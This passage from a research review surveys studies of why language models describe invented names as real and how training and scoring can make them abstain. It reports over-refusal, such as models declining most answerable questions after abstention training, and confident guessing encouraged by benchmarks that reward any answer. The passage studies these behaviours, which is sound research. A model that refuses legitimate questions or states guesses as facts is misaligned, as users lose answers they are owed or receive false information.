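Methods that read the model's internal activity could barely tell Llama's associated hallucinations from correct answers. They scored 0.48 to 0.69 on these hallucinations and 0.86 to 0.93 on other errors, where guessing would score 0.5. A model trained to decline refused 33% of the time for associated hallucinations, compared with 82% for other errors. Some of the similarity between associated hallucinations and correct answers follows from the definition, which selects wrong answers that depend on the name in the way correct ones do. But separate measurements of the name's own representation also showed this similarity.

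Fame alone does not seem to cause these errors. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports a test in which each question about scientists had one right and one wrong candidate. One GPT setting hallucinated in 8.2% of cases where the wrong candidate was more famous than the right one, and in 13.5% of cases where the wrong candidate was not. The errors came from associations between a scientist and a particular award, institution or field. Karpathy has such an association with deep learning, which may have mattered more than his fame.

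### Rare names and invented names

Familiarity is an unreliable guide to existence because many real names are unfamiliar to a model. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested this on four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. For each of four categories, such as athletes and cities, he used 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented ones. Simple measures of how concentrated a model's internal activity was, taken before it began its answer, detected fame rather than existence. They separated famous names from invented ones with scores of 0.95 to 1.00, and from obscure real ones with scores of 0.96 to 1.00.

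For a second study, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) used 1,200 real Polish names from across the whole range of popularity and 240 invented ones. In the largest model from each of four families, a probe separated the real names from the invented ones with scores of 0.86 to 0.93. A classifier given only the spelling scored 0.79, so some of the probes' success may come from how the invented names are spelled.

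In the models with extra Polish training, the signal also rose with a name's popularity. The correlation with Wikipedia page views was 0.57 for the largest Bielik model, compared with about 0.1 for Gemma-4-12B and Qwen3-14B. Brzezinka also compared two other models before and after additional pretraining on Polish text, and the correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.28 in one and from 0.19 to 0.36 in the other. One would expect this if the signal reflects how often a model has seen a name. A real person nobody has written about would then produce much the same signal as an invented one, which may be why Jung and Gonen could use invented names as a stand-in for rare real ones.

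Very high scores can also come from easy test questions. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, report that a probe perfectly separated 50 questions about real things from 50 about invented ones in Gemma 2 2B. The invented things had names like "Norlandia", and the length of the vector for the name's token, measured before the first layer, was enough to classify 83% of the questions correctly. A reader might do as well from the spelling. An invented journal article whose title uses only ordinary words, such as the crab paper, would be a much harder test.

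### Names made of familiar parts

The circuit in Claude suggests how a model might describe a nonexistent item. A name that resembles one the model knows, or combines familiar parts, may activate the "known" features strongly enough to switch off the default even though the model knows nothing about the item. The blended package name `react-codeshift` is a plausible example.

The direct evidence for this is thin, consisting of a handful of published examples. "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men" closely resemble famous names, yet both activated the "unknown" feature in Gemma, and Claude declined to answer about Michael Batkin despite his common first name. A systematic test would need many names that resemble real ones to varying degrees. One reason for these results may be that models store common names as units, which a new combination of familiar words need not match. *On the Representations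 of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) found that the middle-layer vector at a name's last token was enough to recover the whole name if it was frequent in the training text, but not if it was less common.

Brzezinka offers weak evidence for the prediction. Gemma-4-12B declined to answer questions about 81% of obscure real athletes but only 64% of invented ones with Polish-sounding names like "Roman Lewandowicz". The invented names may have seemed more familiar because they were made of more common parts. But each group had only 42 names, so the difference could be due to chance. Among these unfamiliar names, the familiarity signal also barely predicted which ones the model would decline.

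A name can also become familiar because people write about something that does not exist. A model may recognise the phrase "seahorse emoji" as a unit for this reason. A strong familiarity signal would then accurately reflect that the phrase is familiar, but would be misleading as evidence that the emoji exists. This is a guess, since none of these experiments tested emoji or packages.

The process is different when the model supplies the name itself, because the user's request contains no invented name to recognise. A request for five papers on crab behaviour mentions only a familiar topic, and in Claude, familiarity with a topic also seems to suppress the "can't answer" features. Brzezinka reports that Obeso and colleagues have used a familiarity signal to detect invented names while a model is writing a long answer. Such a signal could flag an invented title, but only after the model had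 written much of it.

### Models that have the signal but do not decline

Researchers disagree about how directly a familiarity signal controls refusals. Galeone and colleagues used the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, as Ferrando and colleagues had. They tested a feature that was active on 88% of their invented names and none of their real ones, but strengthening it by up to 50 times did not make the model refuse more often. A direction computed from the average difference between real and invented names made it refuse less often.

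The two results may be compatible. Galeone and colleagues' feature was in layer 22 of 26, while Ferrando and colleagues' best features were around layer 9. Two of the attention heads that retrieve facts about a name are in layers 18 and 20, so a change at layer 22 comes too late to affect them. The later feature might record that a name is unfamiliar without influencing the model's response. Nobody has tested this explanation by strengthening both features on the same questions.

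Brzezinka's experiment on a newer model, Gemma-4-12B, supports Ferrando and colleagues' finding. He steered the model along a familiarity direction at a single layer. Pushing famous athletes towards "unfamiliar" raised the share of refusals from 24% to 100%. Pushing obscure and invented athletes towards "familiar" lowered the share from 73% to 0%, and the model then wrote fluent biographies of people who did not exist. Steering along random directions of the same size never caused a refusal and often turned the output into nonsense. The test covered only athletes, and he computed the direction from the same names he tested it on.

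Gemma-4-12B was also the only one of the four large models in that study that declined to answer any questions. The largest Bielik, Qwen3 and PLLuM models each gave 1,600 answers without a refusal, including 400 about invented names, although probes could find a familiarity signal in all of them. Gemma's refusals did not depend on this signal alone. It declined 52% to 64% of the time for real people, depending on their profession, but only 3% for cities. Brzezinka attributes this to a general caution about biographies.

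Qwen3-1.7B seems to answer by default. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, asked it 784 questions, including 153 about obscure facts from before its training ended. It declined none of those 153 and got about two thirds of them wrong. All 147 of its refusals were to questions about later events, and nearly all of those questions mentioned a year. The model had apparently learned to decline when a question mentioned a recent date, rather than when it failed to recognise something.

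Kazei could make Qwen3-1.7B begin a refusal by steering it, but only about a third of these replies ended as refusals, and the rest went on to answer. Forcing the model to start with the same opening words, without changing its internal activity, worked equally well. The direction he found may therefore control how a reply begins and have little to do with the model's knowledge.

He also compared his probes with classifiers that saw only the text of the question. The probes were better at predicting whether a model would decline or give a wrong answer, by 16.3 percentage points of accuracy for Gemma 2 2B and 7.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B. For Llama 3.2 3B the advantage was 2.2 points, which is within the noise. Many studies of this kind omit the comparison, so some of their high scores may reflect clues in the question.

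Post-training could explain why models differ so much in whether they decline. According to Kazei, Llama 3's developers found questions that the model answered confidently but wrongly and trained it to decline them, while the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no such step. The wrong answers served as labelled errors, but the model learned from them when to decline. For a model that has a familiarity signal but never declines, this kind of training may help more than additional pretraining text about what does not exist.

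## Questions that assume the thing exists, and tests that reward an answer

A model may doubt an unfamiliar name or accept it depending on how the user asks about it. "Is the Battle for Wagner a real event?" leaves room for doubt, while "When did the Battle for Wagner take place?" assumes the battle happened. Jung and Gonen compared these kinds of question using PhantomBench, their collection of invented names. If a model doubts a name when asked one question but describes it as real when asked another, a lack of information can't fully explain the second answer.

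### Building 62,411 names

Jung and Gonen invented names based on 17 sets of real ones, covering medicine, science, law, events, places and creative works. To make a new term, they replaced half of the words in a real one. "Nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry", with "entermolecule" made by blending "enteric" and "macromolecule". For events, places and works, which they call entities, they joined a common pattern such as "Methods in" to a rarer phrase from the same category, such as "Intelligent Human". They then discarded every name that appeared in their corpus, Dolma, in any of four styles of capitalisation, which left 36,901 terms and 25,510 entities.

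Two fluent English speakers rated a sample of the names. They found the invented names about as plausible as rare real ones, but rated the invented entities as less specific, with an average score of 2.64 out of 5, compared with 3.62 for real ones.

The researchers asked whether each thing existed, what it was or meant, when it dated from and where it was. They tested six open models on the full collection and 15 others on smaller subsets. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each reply was an abstention.

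### One name, four questions

The six models' hallucination rates averaged 16.2% for existence, about 22% for dates, about 29% for places, and 33.4% for meaning. Without Gemma 3 12B, by far the worst of the six, the averages for existence and meaning would still be about 10% and 23%.

Three of the 21 models show how much the pattern varies. GPT-OSS 20B is an open reasoning model from OpenAI, tested here at its low reasoning setting.

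| Model and type of name | Existence | Meaning | Date | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, terms | 2.83% | 35.00% | 2.26% | 15.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, entities | 29.33% | 28.59% | 33.25% | 36.17% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, terms | 4.06% | 54.77% | 55.01% | 72.68% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, entities | 4.68% | 61.51% | 56.18% | 80.39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, terms | 14.34% | 26.42% | 0.94% | 3.58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, entities | 7.41% | 7.92% | 1.33% | 3.67% |

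Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never affirmed that invented terms existed, yet it explained the meaning of more than a third of them. The question's assumption that the term exists doesn't fully explain this gap, because Gemini almost always abstained from answering "When did the term originate?", which makes the same assumption. Some of Gemini's explanations may also have been fair readings of an unusual phrase, as with "levamisole dermatitis". The gap disappeared for entities, which are harder to interpret in this way.

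The results from GPT-OSS are better evidence. When asked directly whether the invented names were real, the model affirmed fewer than 5% of them, but it supplied dates for more than half, and nobody can work out a date from the parts of a name. It evidently had enough information to reject most of these names but did not use it when the question assumed they were real.

That information need not be knowledge that the thing doesn't exist. Jung and Gonen also tested rare real names, with at most 15 matches in the corpus, and common ones, with at least 500. Across 64 combinations of model, question and type of name, abstention rates for invented names correlated at 0.755 with those for rare names and 0.322 with those for common ones. This supports their use of invented names as a stand-in for rare ones, but it doesn't show that the rates were equal. Part of the correlation must also arise because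 some models abstain more than others on everything.

These results count against the simplest version of the hypothesis about missing negative examples. A shortage of sentences saying that an event never happened cannot explain why the same model doubts the event in one reply and dates it in another. The inconsistency might instead come from a shortage of replies that reject a question's assumption. When someone in ordinary text asks when a battle took place, the battle is nearly always real and the next sentence often gives a date. Replies that reject the assumption are probably much rarer, so a model may have had little opportunity to learn when to write one. Jung and Gonen did not count such replies in the training text.

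### Size, reasoning and specialist training

Larger models sometimes hallucinated more than smaller ones. In the Qwen3 family, hallucination generally fell as size increased from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, then rose again at 32 billion. When asked where an invented entity was, the 14-billion-parameter model hallucinated 16.08% of the time and the 32-billion-parameter model 43.09%. Llama 3 70B gave a meaning for 50.94% of the invented terms, while the 8-billion-parameter version did so for 26.42%. A larger model may be better at making sense of an odd phrase, but that would not help it find a location.

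Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. The two in this study, GPT-OSS and a version of DeepSeek-R1, usually did well on questions about existence and much worse on the others. More reasoning seemed to help GPT-OSS, whose rate for the meaning of terms fell from 54.77% at the low setting to 41.01% at the medium one. But the researchers could count only finished replies, and at the medium setting GPT-OSS often reached its length limit before answering, finishing only about a quarter of its replies about where terms came from. The improvement may partly reflect which questions it finished.

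Specialist training had mixed effects. On invented medical terms, MedGemma 4B hallucinated 47.22% of the time, compared with 90.13% for the general model Gemma 3 4B. But BioMistral, a biomedical model, hallucinated more often than the general version of Mistral (76.02% against 66.79%), and so did the legal model SaulLM on invented legal terms (89.69% against 63.79%). Knowing more about a field should make it easier to recognise a false term, but further training can also make a model more likely to answer.

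### What the hallucination rate leaves out

A name that does not appear in Dolma may still belong to something real. The corpus contains nothing written after 2023, and the search looked for exact wording, so it would miss a real event that people describe slightly differently. With names as ordinary as "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival", a few of the 62,411 probably belong to real things by coincidence. But these coincidences could not explain the difference between the questions, because the researchers asked all four questions about the same names.

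An abstention can also contain false statements. Jung and Gonen checked 64 abstaining replies by hand and found that 11 included something false about a related subject. For example, Qwen3 8B doubted that there had been a "Delta Air train crash", but then described a 2017 derailment that had grounded a Delta plane. The researchers marked this description as a hallucination. The headline rates count such a reply as a success.

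A low hallucination rate may also reflect general caution, which Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, measured directly. They made 8,000 names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines by mixing the parts of real names. They also had language models propose 1,950 businesses, events and products, and used a web search to check that these did not exist. In a separate test, they asked 5,000 short questions based on Wikipedia articles, which a model trained on Wikipedia should be able to answer. These are the results for seven of their 13 models:

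| Model | Accepted an invented name | Refused an answerable question | Answered it correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.88% | 56.77% | 31.62% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.18% | 83.09% | 8.73% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24.02% | 52.03% | 30.08% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 29.64% | 15.93% | 18.43% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.82% | 20.01% | 39.84% |
| GPT-4o | 42.31% | 4.13% | 52.59% |
| Mistral 7B | 86.36% | 7.77% | 17.34% |

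Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest hallucination rate of the six main models in PhantomBench, but it also refused more than four fifths of the answerable questions, which asked about real things. Caution does not explain every difference between models, though. Qwen2.5 14B was better than Gemma 2 9B at telling when to abstain, since it accepted fewer invented names (Gemma accepted 40.09%) and refused fewer answerable questions (Gemma refused 22.89%).

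All 13 models accepted invented species and medicines more often than invented businesses, events and products. For GPT-4o, the rates were 65.89% and 18.74%. One reason may be that a scientific name contains information a model can repeat. A Claude model wrote that the invented plant "Koponeniella brandegeei" belonged to the genus Koponeniella, which anyone could infer from the name, then described it as a flowering plant from Mexico.

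### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing after post-training because the usual tests reward it. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model's best answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is *p* for answering and 0 for abstaining, so answering scores higher on average whenever the answer has any chance of being right. A random guess at someone's birthday, for example, scores 1/365 of a point on average.

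Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies from 1 to 10. They note that under its grading instructions, a reply that admits ignorance may still score lower than a fair reply that contains a hallucination. They conclude that adding a few tests for hallucination will not change much while the main tests still favour guessing.

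Their remedy is a penalty for wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs *k* points, answering is better than abstaining when

$$p - k(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

To make a model answer only when its confidence is above a threshold *t*, the test should set the penalty *k* to *t*/(1 − *t*), because *k*/(1 + *k*) then equals *t*. Thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 require penalties of 1, 3 and 9. Kalai and colleagues' September 2025 text gives a penalty of 2 for the 0.75 threshold, but a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.

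Some exams for people, such as India's JEE, already deduct marks for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want the mainstream benchmarks to do the same and to state the confidence threshold for answering in each question's instructions. One model can then adjust how often it answers and do well under every penalty, whereas with an unstated threshold, a model that often declines to answer will do best under some penalties and one that rarely declines will do best under others.

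The argument counts every abstention as worth nothing, so it needs an extra step for nonexistent items. "No such article exists" is the correct answer to a question about the crab article, and even a right-or-wrong test could give it a point. But a test rarely rewards this reply if nearly all its questions are about real things. Suppose a share *q* of the unfamiliar names on a test are invented, and a guess about a real one is right with probability *g*. Denying that the thing exists then scores *q* on average, while guessing scores (1 − *q*)*g*. If *g* is 0.1, denial scores higher only when more than about 9% of the unfamiliar names are invented. A test that contains only real names never rewards a denial, and it never produces a labelled error for describing something that doesn't exist.

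### Whether rewards change how often models abstain

The argument shows how to score well on a test, but not that developers have trained models to behave this way. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that they have. It collects more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, including questions that have false premises, lack a necessary detail or have no known answer, and measures how often 20 models abstain.

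One of their experiments used Tülu 3, a series of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of post-training. Fine-tuning on example dialogues and then on people's preferences between answers increased abstention for most kinds of question. Abstention fell after the last stage, reinforcement learning that used automatic checks to reward the model for solving mathematical problems correctly and following precise instructions.

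The scoring argument predicts this result, because the model had nothing to gain from abstaining if an abstention earned no more than a wrong answer. The result is also evidence against the idea that models fail to abstain mainly because they lack labelled errors, since this stage supplied labelled errors as low rewards for wrong answers. Kirichenko and colleagues did not retrain the model with a penalty for wrong answers, which would have been a more direct test.

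They also compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average, even on mathematics and science, the subjects of their extra training. Both had been trained to imitate written solutions, so this result is only indirect evidence about the effect of rewards. When the researchers allowed one of them to reason for longer, its accuracy rose, but its abstention rate stayed the same or fell. The reasoning text often contained doubts about a question, but the model still gave a definite answer. Similarly, *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem can be solved but fail to abstain when it cannot.

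These experiments covered many kinds of unanswerable question, including mathematical problems with a missing number, which are quite different from questions about an invented name. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged the replies and was right on 88% of a sample labelled by people, so small differences between the tested models mean little.

On HalluLens's Wikipedia questions, Llama 3.3 70B answered far more than Llama 3.1 70B and got more right, 39.84% against 30.08%, so it would score higher on a test that counts only right answers. But it also got about 40% wrong, compared with about 18% for the older model. With a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, the older model would score about 12 and the newer one about 0. The newer model also accepted invented names much more often, so anyone choosing between the two on accuracy alone would have picked the model more likely to accept them.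 Meta did not necessarily make these changes to raise test scores.

### Whether models can tell when to abstain

Kirichenko and colleagues do not think that incentives are the whole problem. They found that a system prompt, an instruction placed before the user's question, could increase abstention if it described when a model should not answer, without making models refuse many more answerable questions. This suggests that the models already had some ability to abstain appropriately and needed only a reason to use it, as Kalai and colleagues would expect. But Kirichenko and colleagues consider the prompt a practical aid, unlikely to fix what they see as the underlying fault, that models cannot reason about uncertainty. Jung and Gonen also blame models' inability to identify the limits of their own knowledge.

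This objection has some merit, because a penalty helps only if a model's confidence is informative. If *p* is no higher for real names than for invented ones, the model has to abstain on both or answer about both. GPT-OSS rejected most invented names when asked about them directly, which suggests that at least some models can do better. Measuring how much better would require its answers to the same direct questions about rare real names. If it rejected those too, it would be rejecting unfamiliar names without distinguishing real ones from invented ones.

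Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that their three categories of right, wrong and "I don't know" ignore partial doubt and the difference between small and serious errors. A long biography with one wrong date would count as an error, just like one that is entirely invented. They add that giving a model a search engine does not change the incentive, because a right-or-wrong test still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing.

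### A test that penalises wrong answers

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) describes a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. It consists of difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A model's score rises for correct answers, falls for wrong ones and stays the same when the model abstains. Scores range from −100 to 100, and a model with equal numbers of right and wrong answers gets 0. The scoring follows Kalai and colleagues' rule with a penalty of 1, so a model should answer only when it is more than 50% confident. Because the questions concern real facts, the results show how readily models guess, not how often they accept invented names.

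The test also has a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, rather than among all questions. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, GPT-5 and Grok 4 both answered 39% of the questions correctly, but GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81% and Grok 4's was 64%. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate, 28%, according to Artificial Analysis (2025). Models with the same accuracy can differ considerably in how often they abstain. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that only four of 40 models scored above zero. Gemini 3 Pro led with 13, mainly because it was more accurate.

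bb.lv's *GPT-5.5 at the Top of the AI Rankings* (April 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57%, but a hallucination rate of 86%, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 must therefore have given wrong answers to about 37% of all the questions (86% of the 43% it didn't get right) and abstained on only 6%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 26 and GPT-5.5 scored 20 in the ranking by Artificial Analysis, which penalizes wrong answers. Claude's score and hallucination rate together imply that it was right about 46% of the time and wrong about 20% of the time, so GPT-5.5 would have ranked above it if only correct answers had counted.

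Later models score much higher. Artificial Analysis ranks GPT-6 Astra first with 44, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 43. Claude Fable 5.1 also has the highest accuracy, 67%. If the company still calculates the score the same way, it answered about 24% of the questions incorrectly and abstained on only about 9%. Its hallucination rate would then be around 70%, about twice that of Claude Opus 4.7, although it gave wrong answers only slightly more often. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, has the lowest hallucination rate on the list, 1%, presumably because it abstains on almost every question it cannot answer correctly.

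These scores offer limited support for the idea that a better test will make models more careful. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about seven months after its researchers published the scoring argument, yet the model had a slightly higher hallucination rate than GPT-5. By then, Artificial Analysis had replaced MMLU-Pro, one of the right-or-wrong benchmarks in its main ranking, with AA-Omniscience, although that change may have been too recent to affect the model's training. A developer can also raise a model's AA-Omniscience score by teaching it more facts, without making it more likely to abstain, and much of the improvement since 2025 seems to have come from greater accuracy. Knowing more facts helps less with an invented article, because there is no author for the model to learn. A test that rewards the right reply in such cases would have to mix invented names with real ones and give credit for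 saying that the invented ones do not exist.

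## Supplying the missing negatives in training and by lookup

If models invent things because they lack negative examples, then training them on some should make them invent less, even about names that aren't in those examples. But a model that answers fewer questions will also invent less, so researchers have to count correct answers and needless refusals as well as errors. Developers can also give a model a search tool, so that when a user asks about a title or package name, the tool can report that it has no match.

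### Training on wrong answers

Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, measured the effect of labelled errors separately from that of correct answers. They fine-tuned two versions of Mistral 7B, an open base model, on school science questions. One version learned to give correct answers and the other learned to give wrong ones. For "What can a flower become?", the first trained on "a fruit" and the second on "a leaf". In a multiple-choice test, each option *a* for a question *q* then gets the score

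$$\text{score}(a) = \log p^{+}(a \mid q) - \log p^{-}(a \mid q)$$

where *p*⁺ is the probability from the version trained on correct answers and *p*⁻ is the probability from the other. The combined system, called Likra, picks the option with the highest score. Hamdan and Yuret repeated the experiment with a smaller model and with HellaSwag, a test that asks for the most sensible continuation of a text.

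| Model and test | No fine-tuning | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, science questions | 60.0% | 66.3% | 81.2% |
| Mistral 7B, HellaSwag | 83.2% | 84.7% | 96.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, science questions | 52.2% | 54.9% | 73.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, HellaSwag | 73.1% | 72.5% | 90.7% |

Most of the improvement came from a few hundred examples. For Mistral on the science questions, going from 64 wrong answers to 128 added nearly 15 percentage points, while doubling the number of correct answers typically added less than one. The results were similar with the unmodified base model instead of the version trained on correct answers.

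A few hundred wrong answers about flowers and compounds cannot contain the answers to the 1,172 other questions in the test. Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the model already had the knowledge, and that the wrong answers taught it to separate true answers from plausible ones. Training on correct answers barely lowered the probability of the most plausible wrong ones. The version trained on wrong answers gave correct answers to new questions a lower probability than before, although its fine-tuning never included a correct answer. This is good evidence that labelled errors can help with questions they don't cover.

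The researchers also compared kinds of wrong answer. For the question "Which substance is a compound?", the correct answer was "table salt" and a near miss was "salt water". An irrelevant answer came from another science question ("reduce the energy requirements"), and an unrelated one came from HellaSwag ("is playing the piano"). Near misses helped most. Even unrelated answers raised accuracy to about 70%, compared with 66.3% from correct answers alone, although a model can't learn about compounds from a phrase about a piano. Perhaps the second version had learned how common each phrase is regardless of the question, so subtracting its score removed a bias towards common phrases. That would explain about 4 of the 15 points that wrong answers added.

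For invented references, a near miss would be a title like that of the crab article, and models produce plenty of those. But one option in a multiple-choice question is always right, so Likra never has to reject them all, whereas a model asked to choose the author of a nonexistent article should. Likra also only scores answers it is given. Hamdan and Yuret say that its two-part design makes generating text difficult, and they suggest using it to detect hallucinations. Their result therefore fits the theorem that labelled errors make detection possible better than it fits the claim that labelled errors would stop a model from inventing things.

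### Training on "I don't know"

In an earlier method, *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) asked a model every question in a training set and noted which ones it got right. They then fine-tuned it on the correct answers, each followed by "I am sure" if the model had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. The model's wrong answers did not appear in the training text, so the method used no labelled errors.

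The R-Tuning paper tested three models of 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters on NEC, a set of questions about made-up concepts. After R-Tuning, the models refused to answer between 95.7% and 99.2% of the questions. After ordinary fine-tuning, they refused between 1.0% and 20.6%, even though the prompt told them they could refuse. R-Tuning thus taught the models to refuse questions about invented things, although the training data contained no statements that anything doesn't exist.

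Zhang and colleagues also tried a version that never checked whether the model was right. It sampled ten answers to each question and marked the half of the questions with the most varied answers as "unsure". In 8 of 12 comparisons, this version was better at giving correct answers more confidence than wrong ones. Disagreement among a model's answers seems about as useful for this purpose as a record of its mistakes.

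A model that refuses every unfamiliar question would also score well on NEC, and later tests suggest that R-Tuning can produce a model close to this. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied a version of R-Tuning to a newer model, using "I don't know" as the correct reply to questions the model could not answer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the original model had solved 83.0%, while the retrained one solved 2.4% and declined to answer 91.3%.

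Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, offer an explanation. A model may be unable to connect an unfamiliar question with its answer, but it can still lower its loss by learning what kind of answer unfamiliar questions tend to get. Its best blind guess is

$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{(x,\,s) \in D_{\text{unf}}} \mathcal{L}(P, s)$$

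where *D*_unf is the set of unfamiliar fine-tuning examples, *x* is a question, *s* is the reply the model should learn, and 𝓛 is the loss. The guess *P* does not depend on *x*, so the model can use it for every unfamiliar question.

To test this, Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions chosen so that the answer to every unfamiliar one was B or C. As new questions became less familiar, the model's predictions moved towards an even split between B and C, which showed that it had learned how to answer when unsure without learning anything about the questions themselves.

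In a second experiment, they labelled unfamiliar trivia questions "I don't know", and the model gave that reply more often the less familiar a new question was. When they assigned the same number of "I don't know" labels at random, familiarity did not affect how often the model gave the reply. The effect therefore depended on which questions had the label, which agrees with Ferrando and colleagues' suggestion that fine-tuning attaches refusals to a familiarity signal that the base model already has. It also means that the model will decline questions about invented articles and obscure real ones for the same reason, which is that both are unfamiliar.

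True examples can even make a model less accurate. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a Google model, on facts it didn't know (it had never given the right answer in 170 attempts). The model learned these facts slowly, and early in training it still correctly recalled 95.6% of the facts it had known best. By the time it had memorised all the new facts, that figure had fallen to 55.8%.

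Accuracy also dropped on kinds of question that were not in the training data. Gekhman and colleagues think the model had learned to give answers without any basis in its existing knowledge. They measured accuracy but did not examine the wrong answers, so ordinary forgetting could explain some of the drop. Either way, developers can increase a model's errors in post-training without showing it anything false, and giving it more statements of what exists would not help.

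Replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" prevented most of this damage. After ordinary fine-tuning on an even mix of known and unknown facts, the model answered every test question and got 43.0% right. With the new labels, it answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right. Over the whole test, correct answers fell from 43% to about 36% and wrong ones from 57% to about 22%, so the model avoided about five errors for each correct answer it lost.

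### Rewarding abstention more than error

Reinforcement learning can apply Kalai and colleagues' scoring argument directly. *TruthRL* gives a correct answer 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) credits Godin and colleagues with a similar reward in 2019.

The training algorithm samples several replies to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose it samples an abstention and a wrong answer. If both score −1, neither is above average and the model learns nothing. If the abstention scores 0, the average is −0.5, and training makes abstention more likely. If most of the replies in a larger group are correct, the average is above 0, and training makes abstention less likely.

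Wei and colleagues compared this with a reward that scored abstentions −1, the same as errors. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on questions from CRAG, a test of factual knowledge. Before training, the model answered 40.1% of the test questions correctly and 44.5% wrongly. After training with the penalty for abstaining, it answered 42.8% correctly and 57.2% wrongly, and never declined. After training with the neutral score, it answered 38.7% correctly and 16.3% wrongly, and declined the other 45%.

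This comparison is one of the best tests of the hypothesis because both versions received labelled errors, as low scores for wrong answers. Only the score for abstaining differed, yet the first version made more than three times as many errors as the second. Labelled errors alone did not teach the model to abstain. One limitation is that the questions had real answers, so the experiment measured wrong facts rather than inventions.

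The training seems mainly to have set how sure the model must be before it answers. Wei and colleagues raised the reward for abstaining from 0 to 0.5, so the model had to be more than 75% sure, rather than 50%, for answering to have a higher expected reward than abstaining. In a version of the test that supplied relevant documents, wrong answers fell from 19.4% to 15.8% after this change, and correct ones fell from 56.6% to 50.5%.

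The model with the neutral reward declined fairly selectively. On the hardest questions, which almost no method got right, it declined 84.5% of the time. On GSM8K it declined only 2.7% of the problems and solved 84.6%, slightly more than before.

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) had less success with the same reward in *KARL*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google, and also tested it on biomedical questions from BioASQ.

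| Training | Natural Questions: correct / wrong / declined | BioASQ: correct / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% / 55.3% / 6.0% | 55.8% / 43.9% / 0.3% |
| Reward for correct answers only | 56.3% / 43.7% / 0.0% | 66.0% / 34.0% / 0.0% |
| *TruthRL*'s reward | 34.9% / 11.5% / 53.6% | 39.0% / 4.0% / 57.0% |
| *KARL*'s method | 42.7% / 16.7% / 40.6% | 57.7% / 9.5% / 32.8% |

Before training with *TruthRL*'s reward, the model got 55.8% of the BioASQ questions right. Afterwards, it attempted only 43.0%, so it declined at least 12.8% of the questions despite having answered them correctly before. Not all of these refusals were necessarily needless, since some of the earlier answers may have been lucky guesses. Qwen2.5 7B declined even more often after training, refusing 83.0% of Natural Questions and getting 11.9% right, about half its original share.

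Gao and colleagues call this the abstention trap. Early in training, many groups of replies contain only errors and abstentions, so the abstentions there score above average. The model then abstains more and produces fewer correct answers for training to reinforce. If every reply in a group is an abstention, they all score the same and learning stops.

*KARL*'s method rewards abstention only when none of the model's sampled replies is correct, and otherwise penalises it as heavily as a wrong answer. For part of the data, the first stage of training rewards only correct answers. Llama gave more correct answers on both tests than before training, and far fewer wrong ones.

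*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead adjusts the reward for abstaining according to the share of attempted answers in a group that are right. If one attempt in six is right, abstaining earns a bonus of 0.67, and if five in six are right, it gets a penalty of the same size. This method beat *TruthRL*'s reward on 17 of AbstentionBench's 31 datasets. That is weak evidence, because a method no better than *TruthRL*'s would win on at least 17 by chance about a third of the time, and Pan and colleagues trained each model only once.

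*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (2026) proves that penalising errors can make certain kinds of learner abstain on everything, which may be a more general difficulty. It suggests that *TruthRL* and *TIAR* avoided this partly because their training data was selected or came with retrieved documents.

### When a search finds nothing

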